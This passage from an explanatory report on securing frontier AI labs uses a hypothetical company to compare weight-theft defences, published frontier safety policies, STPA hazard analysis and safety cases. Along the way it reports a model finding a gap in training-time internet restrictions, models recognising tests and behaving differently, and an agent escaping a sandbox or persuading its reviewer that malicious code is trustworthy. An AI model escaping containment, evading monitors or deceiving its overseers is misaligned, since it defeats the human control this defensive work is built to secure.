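The limit works less well for a model that Larkfield sells access to. Ten million answers a day at 4 kilobytes each come to 40 gigabytes, and an attacker who took over the whole connection could send the weights out in 50 days. This may be one reason the experts disagreed so strongly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

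R5, the leak of algorithmic insights, gets more attention under this approach than under any earlier one. The team couldn't estimate how often such leaks happen, but here it only needs to know that even amateurs could exploit some of the channels and that the first measures are cheap. Larkfield can train its staff to be careful in conversation, introduce proper exit procedures and stop sharing complete methods with everyone.

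Formal compartments would be more disruptive. Suppose 60 people know a whole training method, and Larkfield divides it into three parts so that only six people still know all of it. Someone who overhears one of the other 54 at dinner would then learn at most a third of the method. But a researcher investigating a fault that involves two parts would have to find one of the six. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to consider how long an insight will stay valuable. If rivals are likely to discover the method within three months, Larkfield shouldn't spend six months building compartments around it.

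The team can't go straight to SL3, though. RAND generally recommends that a company get one level working well before it invests in the next, and Larkfield doesn't yet meet SL1, because anyone with a stolen password can log in to its cluster. So the team would first introduce security keys, which would address much of R2, then restrict access to the weights and begin the cheap measures for R5. Whether Larkfield should go on to SL4 depends largely on what a thief could do with its next model.

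## The case for letting model capability set the level of security

Larkfield can test what a thief could do with its next model, but it can't measure how likely a researcher is to take a bribe. Some of the team therefore want to base the company's security requirements on those tests. If the tests showed that the model could do serious harm in the wrong hands, Larkfield would have to meet a stronger security standard before going any further. Until they showed that, it would keep its current security.

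Several leading AI companies have published frontier safety policies built on this idea. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company says stronger protection is needed.

It makes little sense to pay for SL4 to guard a model that is no more dangerous than ones anybody can download. Testing a model's capabilities can also reveal possible harm to people outside the company. Larkfield's $500 million estimate for R1, the risk that a researcher copies the weights, did not include that harm. And a company can set its capability thresholds early, before it has a finished model that it badly wants to sell.

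### From a test result to a deadline

The company first describes a harm and the level of model capability that would make that harm much more likely. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

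Evaluators then test the model. They can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that need some of the same skills, and experts try to get the model to give dangerous help. If the model reaches the threshold, or comes so close that evaluators can't rule it out, the policy requires a particular security standard. Managers compare that standard with the security they have, and either go ahead or hold the model back until the security work is done.

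A company that waits until a model reaches a capability threshold will often start security work too late. Suppose Larkfield needs nine months to reach SL3, which it requires once a model scores 80 on a test of biological skills, and its models have been gaining 5 points a month. It should start work when a model scores 35, because the remaining 45 points would take nine months at that rate.

### What triggers what at three companies

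Companies revise these policies often. The comparison uses Anthropic's July 2026 version, version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

| Company | What the model can do | Security called for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | The company's own ASL-3 standard, or better |
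| Anthropic | Replace the scarce experts needed for new kinds of these weapons, or dramatically speed up AI research | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Roughly SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Accelerate AI research; automate it | Roughly SL3; roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI | "High": make existing routes to severe harm worse | OpenAI's own list of controls |
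| OpenAI | "Critical": open up new routes to severe harm | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a standard |

For models that can help with weapons, Google DeepMind calls for SL2 security, which is meant to stop a lone hacker, while Anthropic calls for ASL-3, which is meant to stop organised criminals as well. The two companies could run the same test, get the same result and prepare for different attackers. A capability test doesn't measure who would want to steal the model, so somebody still has to judge that.

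The attackers a developer should defend against also depend on the capability threshold. For weapons that a small team could make with a model's help, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For automated AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. OpenAI's list covers familiar measures such as access management and defence in depth, but doesn't tie them to RAND's classes of attacker.

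### Anthropic's move to ASL-3

The most detailed public example is *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, Anthropic's models had run under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2).

Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold when it released the model with stronger protections. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well short of the threshold but had improved on some of the biological tasks, so Anthropic decided to use the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model whatever the tests found. It wanted the controls ready before it needed them, and it expected to make mistakes that it could only fix through practice. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried, so Anthropic could no longer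 rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating the model at release and said it might return to ASL-2 protections if the results allowed.

Anthropic seems right not to have waited. If it was too cautious, it spent money on controls it would probably have needed within a year or so anyway, whereas it couldn't have recalled stolen weights if it had waited and been wrong.

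ASL-3 covers theft by activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as broad, untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using undiscovered flaws. Anthropic reasons that a model at this threshold shouldn't add much to what these attackers can already do. That is reasonable for weapons, since a state has its own biologists. But a state might steal the model for another purpose and then lose control of it, and people who lack that expertise could get a copy.

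The ASL-3 standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. Anthropic defines the term broadly, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. All forty of Larkfield's researchers would qualify, so R1 falls outside ASL-3. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an insider with access, so a company that met ASL-3 couldn't assume it had reached SL3.

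Anthropic broadened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the change a minor revision, but it would matter a lot to an assessor at Larkfield because it determines whether the standard covers the risk at or near the top of the register.

To choose its controls, Anthropic considered six attack vectors, consulted outside experts and ran simulated attacks. It then added more than 100 controls. These are some of them, matched roughly to the vectors they address:

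| Attack vector | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| Employees' laptops and phones | Only approved programs can run |
| Suppliers and outside software | Checks on packages; extra review and digital signatures for some code changes |
| Break-ins, hidden devices and coercion | Layered office security; rules for guests |
| Cloud systems | Divided networks; security review of infrastructure changes |
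| Gaining extra permissions | A second person approves each request for access to the weights |
| Copying data out | Limits on how fast data can leave |

An employee who needs the weights must get the second person's approval, use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. These controls would hinder Larkfield's dishonest researcher, even though ASL-3 isn't meant to stop her.

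The limit on outgoing data was the most experimental control, and Anthropic called its first version preliminary. It hoped eventually to lower the limit enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would struggle to copy the weights before somebody noticed. In the meantime, setting limits forced its engineers to find out where data was leaving and why.

In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic also expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security. It reported 5.2%, just within that range, counting people in "security-adjacent" roles. Outsiders can't tell how many of the people counted worked mainly on protecting the weights. Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them.

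### What changed in version 3.0

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that promise with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

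The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself matters most for security. At the threshold for automated AI research, it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. For itself, it promises ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and AI systems that search those logs for threats. These could be valuable, but a company could do all of them without reaching SL4.

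Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

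Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. That may be the most likely situation, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

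Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky also defends the change, in a personal capacity, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thinks people had too easily come to see the old policy as binding.

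Critics reply that a commitment is most useful when it is inconvenient. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing the company of recklessness and of weakening its safety commitments. *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

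Anthropic's argument is stronger for pausing than for security. A company that stops training falls behind, and its rivals may carry on as before. A company that secures its weights also loses some speed, but it keeps a careless rival from catching up by stealing them. This benefit doesn't depend on the rival's cooperation, but it shrinks if several companies have equally good models, because a thief can then steal from the least protected one. The case for acting alone is therefore strongest when a company is ahead, which is also when Anthropic still promises to delay.

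### Standards that a company can fail

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies as risk management, using 65 criteria drawn from established practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

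The researchers found that companies generally don't say in numbers how much risk they will tolerate, or which capabilities would make them pause. Measurable thresholds for security were also missing. The scores are based on documents, so a company with good security and a vague policy would score badly. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Still, a vague standard is a practical problem, because managers who want to release a model can usually decide they have met it.

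ASL-3 is hard to fail because it requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights", and the company itself judges whether it is. Larkfield could write a test that is easier to fail, in which a hired team with $1 million and six months tries to copy a dummy file from the weight server. If the team succeeds, Larkfield does not release the model.

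Even that test would need repeating. A team with a 30% chance of success would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so three failures would be weak evidence that Larkfield could stop the team. More attempts would cost more and take longer, which may explain why companies prefer to describe their controls. A company that can't afford many attempts could at least publish how many it made and what happened.

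### Tests that come too late

This approach depends on tests finding a dangerous ability before someone steals the model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Its earlier policy had also mentioned a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold, but the company found that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its methods.

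The tests have become harder to interpret since then. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Its August risk report lists other limitations, including that a model's abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

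Faster progress also shortens the warning time. If Larkfield's models began to gain 10 points a month instead of 5, they would cover the 45 points between its trigger and its threshold in four and a half months, but reaching SL3 would still take nine. Such a speedup is plausible. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*.

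Supporters can answer that a company may act on a forecast. Anthropic now counts its automated-research threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

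Anthropic used this rule in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the earlier one was about a model and the later one was about where the research is heading.

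A forecast gives more warning than a test but is easier to dispute. Managers who dislike the cost of SL4 can forecast slower progress, and no test score will be available in time to show they are wrong. The company can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, three months after version 3.0 took effect, to track the threat better. The revision may well have been an improvement, but anyone comparing two assessments needs to check that the threshold stayed the same.

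### Models that only the company uses

A thief can steal a model's weights before its release. The weights exist from the first day of training, and employees may use a finished model for weeks or months before customers do. A policy that required stronger security only at release would leave the newest model exposed while few outsiders could know what it was capable of.

Anthropic partly deals with this. Its risk reports must cover any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, including any model it uses for large-scale research without human involvement. If it decides between reports that it is using such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its August risk report also describes a review before internal deployment.

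But the 30 days start when the company reaches its decision, and the rule only requires it to publish an analysis by the end of them. Suppose Larkfield's researchers start using a new model on March 1, the company decides on April 15 that the model is much riskier than the last one, and it publishes its analysis on May 15. The company has followed the rule, but a thief has had 75 days to steal the model while the old defences were still in place.

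A stricter approach would require the stronger security before training begins, based on what the company expects the model to be able to do. Anthropic did something like this in the autumn of 2026. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as announcing on November 30 that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had at the time, and had delayed the start of training from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

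Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the work includes highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mint reports that Amodei said the delay could run past January if progress disappointed him.

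Defenders of version 3.0 can point out that Anthropic stopped even though it had weakened its promise to do so, while critics can reply that the company chose the standard, the length of the delay and when to announce it. Some SL5 preparations take years, so a six-week delay only leaves time to finish work that is already well under way.

### What the tests would decide at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's current model scores 40 on the biological test. That is above the company's trigger of 35, so Larkfield should be working towards SL3 now. At the present rate of progress, the deadline is eight months away. R1 and R2, the outsider in the training cluster, come first because both could lead to someone stealing the weights. If the model had scored 15, the team could have put off the more expensive parts of SL3 and perhaps spent the money on R4, the tampered software package.

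The score doesn't measure the risk from intruders who only want computing time, so Larkfield should introduce security keys regardless of the score. R5, the leak of algorithmic insights, is also easy to overlook. ASL-3 covers only weights, but a rival who learned Larkfield's methods could train a model that passes the same threshold. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect such methods.

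R3, the agent that escapes during outside testing, is a more awkward case because Larkfield sends its agents to the outside firm partly to find out how dangerous they are. An agent could escape during the same test the company was relying on to learn how strong the sandbox needed to be.

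## The case for starting from unacceptable losses

Larkfield has to decide how to contain its agent at the outside firm before it knows how dangerous the agent is. Its safety engineers would first list the losses that must not happen, such as damage to a stranger's computers during a test, and then work backwards to the rules that would prevent them.

In aviation and other hazardous industries, accidents can happen even when every part works. Investigators think NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software treated the jolt of the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The sensors had registered a real movement and the software had followed its specification, so an engineer who checked them separately could have passed both.

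Supporters argue that this approach covers both accidents and attacks. If Larkfield's agent can't reach strangers' systems, those systems are protected whether the danger comes from the agent, a careless engineer or a spy. The team also doesn't have to guess who would want to cause the harm, which matters for R3 because it may be a harm that nobody wants.

### How STPA works

The best-known method of this kind is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages.

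Analysts first list the losses that the people affected won't accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. An unlocked gate beside a railway is a hazard even on days when no child walks through it. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a constraint, which here is that the gate must stay locked.

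Next, the analysts draw a diagram, called a control structure, of who directs what. Each controller, whether a person, a team or a program, gives instructions to something and receives information back from it.

In the third stage, the analysts ask how each instruction could be unsafe. It could be unsafe if nobody gives it, if giving it causes a hazard, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for the causes, which include broken equipment but also missing information, conflicting goals and false beliefs about what is happening, and write constraints that would remove them.

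The security variant, STPA-Sec, follows the same stages but also considers deliberate interference. An alert might fail to arrive because a server is overloaded or because someone has blocked it. Requiring the engineer on duty to halt the test whenever alerts stop arriving could cover both cases. Mylius notes that security specialists more often say "vulnerability" than "hazard", the STPA term.

### R3 and the testing firm

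For R3, the loss is that Larkfield's test harms outsiders. The hazard is that the agent can reach a system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part, which could be true for weeks before anyone is hurt. This gives two constraints. The agent must not be able to reach such a system, and if it reaches one anyway, someone must notice and stop the test before the agent can do damage.

The register described the testing firm as a supplier with a weak sandbox. In the diagram, the firm's staff are controllers too:

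| Who gives instructions | To whom or what | Instructions | Information back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's head of evaluations | The testing firm's manager | Start, change or cancel a test | A report after the test |
| The firm's manager | The firm's duty engineer | Which tests to run | A summary each morning |
| The firm's duty engineer | The sandbox and the agent | Open or close connections; start or stop the agent | Live alerts and logs |

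Larkfield hears nothing while a test is running, and the engineer who sees the alerts has no direct contact with the people who know what the agent can do.

The team then takes one instruction, "stop the agent", and finds four ways it could go wrong:

- The agent reaches a stranger's system and the engineer doesn't stop it.
- The engineer stops it halfway through changing a stranger's system, which then no longer works.
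- The engineer stops it only after it has copied a stranger's data.
- The engineer stops it but restarts it before anyone has closed the route out.

A late stop could have several causes. The engineer might see an alert at 2 a.m. and wait for permission, because the contract doesn't say whether she may interrupt a test that Larkfield is paying for. Or she might think the agent is attacking a practice target, since the test is supposed to include attacks. The team turns these causes, and others it finds, into constraints:

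| Cause | Constraint | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has a route out | No connection to outside systems exists while an agent is running | The firm's head of infrastructure |
| The engineer waits for permission | The duty engineer may stop any test without asking | Larkfield's lawyers, who put it in the contract |
| The engineer mistakes a real system for a practice target | The engineer has a list of practice targets and treats everything else as real | The firm's manager |
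| Larkfield learns of alerts only from the report | Alerts go to both companies, and the test stops automatically if nobody answers within ten minutes | Larkfield's head of evaluations |
| Larkfield sends a stronger agent without warning | Larkfield tells the firm what a new agent can do, and no test starts until the firm has rechecked the sandbox | Larkfield's head of evaluations |

A list of controls would have prompted Larkfield to agree security terms with the firm, but this analysis suggests what those terms should be. It also makes Larkfield's own staff responsible for three of the five constraints, although the register entry made R3 look like the firm's problem.

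OpenAI was late to stop a training run in September 2026, after one of its models found a gap in the internet restrictions around its training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But staff didn't shut the run down until about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". An assessor who tested only the monitor and the reviewer's response time would have found that both worked.

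A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule for when an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). This constraint has a deadline and named teams, which is consistent with STPA. If the rule covered the September run, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

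### Applications to frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's code to outsiders. He took the scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety argument for such an agent. He started from six losses and 18 hazards, then traced four unsafe actions to possible causes.

In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to send code out but delays the shutdown, because managers want the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the person who checks its work that a malicious solution is trustworthy, partly because the same person always does the checking and the agent has time to build a relationship with them. Mylius argues that addressing such causes would strengthen the original safety argument.

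However, the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. His study is good evidence that STPA can uncover organisational problems that an informal analysis misses, but it doesn't show that STPA finds more than a careful team would with a different method.

A year later, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) published a broader study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to model a generic frontier company whose engineers write code with AI agents, and applied STPA along with two related methods.

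One of these, STECA, treats companies' published safety policies as a description of who does what. Four activities in those policies had no named owner, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting AI systems. The policies gave someone the authority to expand a model's use but named nobody who could narrow it. Companies may well have such people without saying so in public. Applying STPA itself showed that the command to stop an agent could come too late, because of slow procedures or delayed information, even if everyone made the right decision.

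Analysts use the third method, FRAM, to study how ordinary work can weaken safeguards without anything failing. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change seems sensible, but together they remove the overlap between controls. A new model can have a similar effect immediately if the monitoring was designed for the old one. This is a good reason for Larkfield's rule about stronger agents.

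Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of this happens in practice, because only the companies have the necessary data. They did discard two of their initial FRAM findings, one because existing controls made it unrealistic and the other because it concerned only ordinary software quality management.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A manager can't tell from a list of constraints whether to go ahead with a test. Many safety-critical industries use a safety case for that decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

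Mylius shows how to build a safety case from STPA. The main claim is that the system is safe in a particular setting. It depends on claims that the company has prevented each loss, and those depend on claims about the hazards behind each loss. The argument continues through the unsafe actions and their causes to evidence that specific measures are in place. If an incident later disproves an assumption, the company can trace which claims depended on it.

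Part of Larkfield's case for R3 might look like this:

| Part | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Testing the new agent at the outside firm won't harm outsiders |
| Argument | The agent has no route out, and if one appears, the duty engineer will stop the test before the agent can do damage |
| Evidence | Hired experts failed to escape the sandbox in two weeks; in four daytime drills, the engineer stopped the test within six minutes |
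| Open assumptions | The agent is no better at escaping than the experts; engineers respond as quickly at night; six minutes is fast enough |

Each open assumption becomes a work item. Larkfield can ask for an unannounced drill at 3 a.m., have the agent itself look for gaps in a more isolated copy of the sandbox, and measure how much an agent can do in six minutes. If the night drill took 40 minutes, Larkfield would have to change the arrangements or give up the claim. A "low" rating for R3 could stay in place after the same result, because nobody had stated what the rating depended on.

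### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and because it would be difficult to make a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

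The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. The technical safeguards are alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating at their tasks, repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, monitor agents live and keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, so a developer would need separate arguments for those stages.

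Several senior leaders should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The leaders responsible for the run should answer for the case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

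OpenAI resumed its paused training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, a system called Control Room checks that the job has permission to continue. Control Room can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and it blocks all requests if it fails.

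Those 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop the job, so a faster switch wouldn't have cleared up the confusion in September. The Insider reports that the monitoring model can now send the stop instruction itself, which could avoid the wait for a person to decide.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow down releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the training guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be a huge improvement if fully implemented. Outsiders can't easily check whether they are, because even if every job has an approved case, outsiders don't know how good the cases are.

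### The time it takes and the missing ranking

Critics say STPA is too slow for an AI company. If Larkfield's full diagram had 60 instructions, the team would have to consider 240 ways they could go wrong before looking for causes. Mylius responds by citing a trial at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of its services. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The estimate relies on hindsight, and the trial wasn't about AI, but it took little staff time for a company of Google's size.

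Five months is still too long for a decision due this quarter. Mylius recommends starting with the losses that matter most, and thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. Larkfield could analyse only R3 for now. It could also use a language model to suggest possible causes, as Carlucci and colleagues did, though they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

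STPA also doesn't rank its findings. Carlucci and colleagues left theirs unranked because the public record lacks the data to estimate likelihood and severity, and any estimates would have looked more reliable than they were. They leave the ranking to people inside each company, who can see its past incidents and how quickly staff respond to alerts.

Larkfield can rank the work within R3. Letting the duty engineer stop a test requires almost no effort and helps whichever route the agent takes, so it should come first. But the analysis doesn't show whether R3 deserves engineers' time more than R1, the researcher who copies the weights. Weight theft is also a loss that must not happen, so the team has to choose between them by estimate or judgment.

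The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams from the same sources. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgments visible. An analyst who left the testing firm off Larkfield's diagram would miss the problems with the contract, but a colleague reading the diagram could see that the firm had been left out.

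### Writing a case for a decision already made

People who write a safety case often want the project to go ahead, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found that people involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Mylius draws on the review to argue that an analysis should lead to action.

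A veto helps only if someone is willing to use it, and the leaders who review a case at OpenAI may also want the model. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that companies need to change their culture as well as their rules, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

Supporters of STPA can reply that it makes analysts ask how a system could cause harm before anyone argues that it won't. But a well-written case can still sway reviewers. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar problem in code review, where a person who reads an AI agent's explanation alongside its code may just confirm the explanation. Larkfield could give a second team the claim and the evidence, and ask why the claim might be false before showing them the argument.

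Outside reviewers have less reason to want a particular answer. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is due to test four claims about OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. However, researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think such assessors' access is too narrow. Larkfield would need another outside reviewer for R3, because the testing firm would be judging its own sandbox and could lose a customer if it found a fault.

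## How a risk becomes a task that someone owns

Each of the six methods would give Larkfield a list of findings, but a finding changes nothing until somebody acts on it. One finding is "access to weights is too broad". Everyone on the team agrees, but they can't tell from the wording who should act, by when, or how much access would be acceptable.

The company has to choose a treatment and turn it into tasks that somebody has the authority and the money to finish.

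### Choosing a treatment

A company can reduce, avoid, transfer or accept a risk, and the choice is often harder than it was for the clinic's laptops. Larkfield could avoid R3, the agent that escapes during outside testing, by ending the outside tests, but it would then release agents that no outsider had examined. It could transfer part of the risk with a contract that makes the testing firm pay for any damage, which would limit Larkfield's losses but wouldn't protect anyone whose computers the agent broke into. Larkfield therefore chooses to reduce the risk with a stronger sandbox, and must then decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

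CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, gives its staff two choices once they have analysed a finding. They can call the risk acceptable and justify that in writing, or call it unacceptable and plan how to reduce it. Without a rule like this, a finding can stay undecided in a risk register for years, and the company has accepted the risk without anyone taking responsibility for it.

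The person who wants a risk accepted shouldn't be the one who approves it. The CMS *Plan of Action and Milestones Handbook*, last reviewed in 2023, lets the manager responsible for a system argue for accepting a risk only in rare cases. The chief information officer or the authorising official (a senior person who answers for letting the system run) then decides. Staff must review each acceptance at least once a year.

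At Larkfield, the head of research shouldn't be able to accept R1, the risk that a researcher copies the weights, because her department benefits from easy access while the whole company would bear the loss from a theft. Larkfield could let department heads accept up to $100,000 of expected annual loss, let the chief executive accept up to $5 million, and send anything larger to the board, including R1 at $10 million.

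Each signature should have an expiry date and a condition that cancels it early, such as a new model that scores much higher on the biological test. Even the board can accept losses only on the company's behalf, and the people a stolen model might harm haven't agreed to the risk.

### Rewriting a vague finding

People often turn a finding into a task by writing "ensure" before the result they want. In an example from CMS, a team's vulnerability scans, which search for known weaknesses, miss some of its computers. The unacceptable plan has one step, "Ensure vulnerability scanning covers the entire environment", and a date. The acceptable plan has five steps, each with a date: the team reviews its inventory of computers, updates the scanner to match, runs a scan, sets up a process to keep the inventory current, and checks a new scan against the updated list. With these dates, a manager could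 tell partway through whether the team was late.

CMS also requires staff to look for the root cause before they write the plan. Larkfield's engineers ask why forty researchers have standing access, and find that the software for running experiments can only read the weights from an ordinary file, so anyone who can run an experiment can also copy the file. If Larkfield just removed the permissions, researchers with deadlines would probably borrow each other's logins. The fix has to include new software, so it will cost more than the two engineers in the original plan.

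The engineers also find that 16 of the forty would still need the files themselves most weeks. Whoever approves that many requests might stop reading them carefully. The team had assumed that a second approval would stop nine attempts in ten. It now counts only the 24 researchers who would lose access to the files altogether, which reduces R1 by 60%. This is what the finding looks like as a task record:

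| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Forty researchers have standing access to the weights, and any of them could copy the weights alone (R1) |
| Root cause | Experiments can only read the weights from a file that the user can also copy |
| Treatment | Reduce |
| Task A | End standing access. Run experiments through a service that doesn't release the weights. Anyone who needs the files requests access, which a second person approves and which expires after eight hours |
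| Owner | Head of infrastructure, who may remove anyone's access without the research department's consent |
| Budget | $1.5 million, already approved |
| Deadline | March 31 |
| Milestones | List every copy of the weights by December 31; move half the experiments to the service by February 15; remove standing access by March 15 |
| Depends on | Security keys at every login |
| Exit criterion | No account has standing access, and every known copy of the weights is behind the approval system |
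| Test | A hired tester with an ordinary researcher's account spends two weeks trying to copy a dummy weight file, and fails |
| Who tests | An outside team that reports to the head of security |
| Remaining risk | $4 million a year, accepted by the chief executive for 12 months |

The owner's authority matters because a junior security analyst could send reminders every week but couldn't take access away from a senior researcher who refused to give it up.

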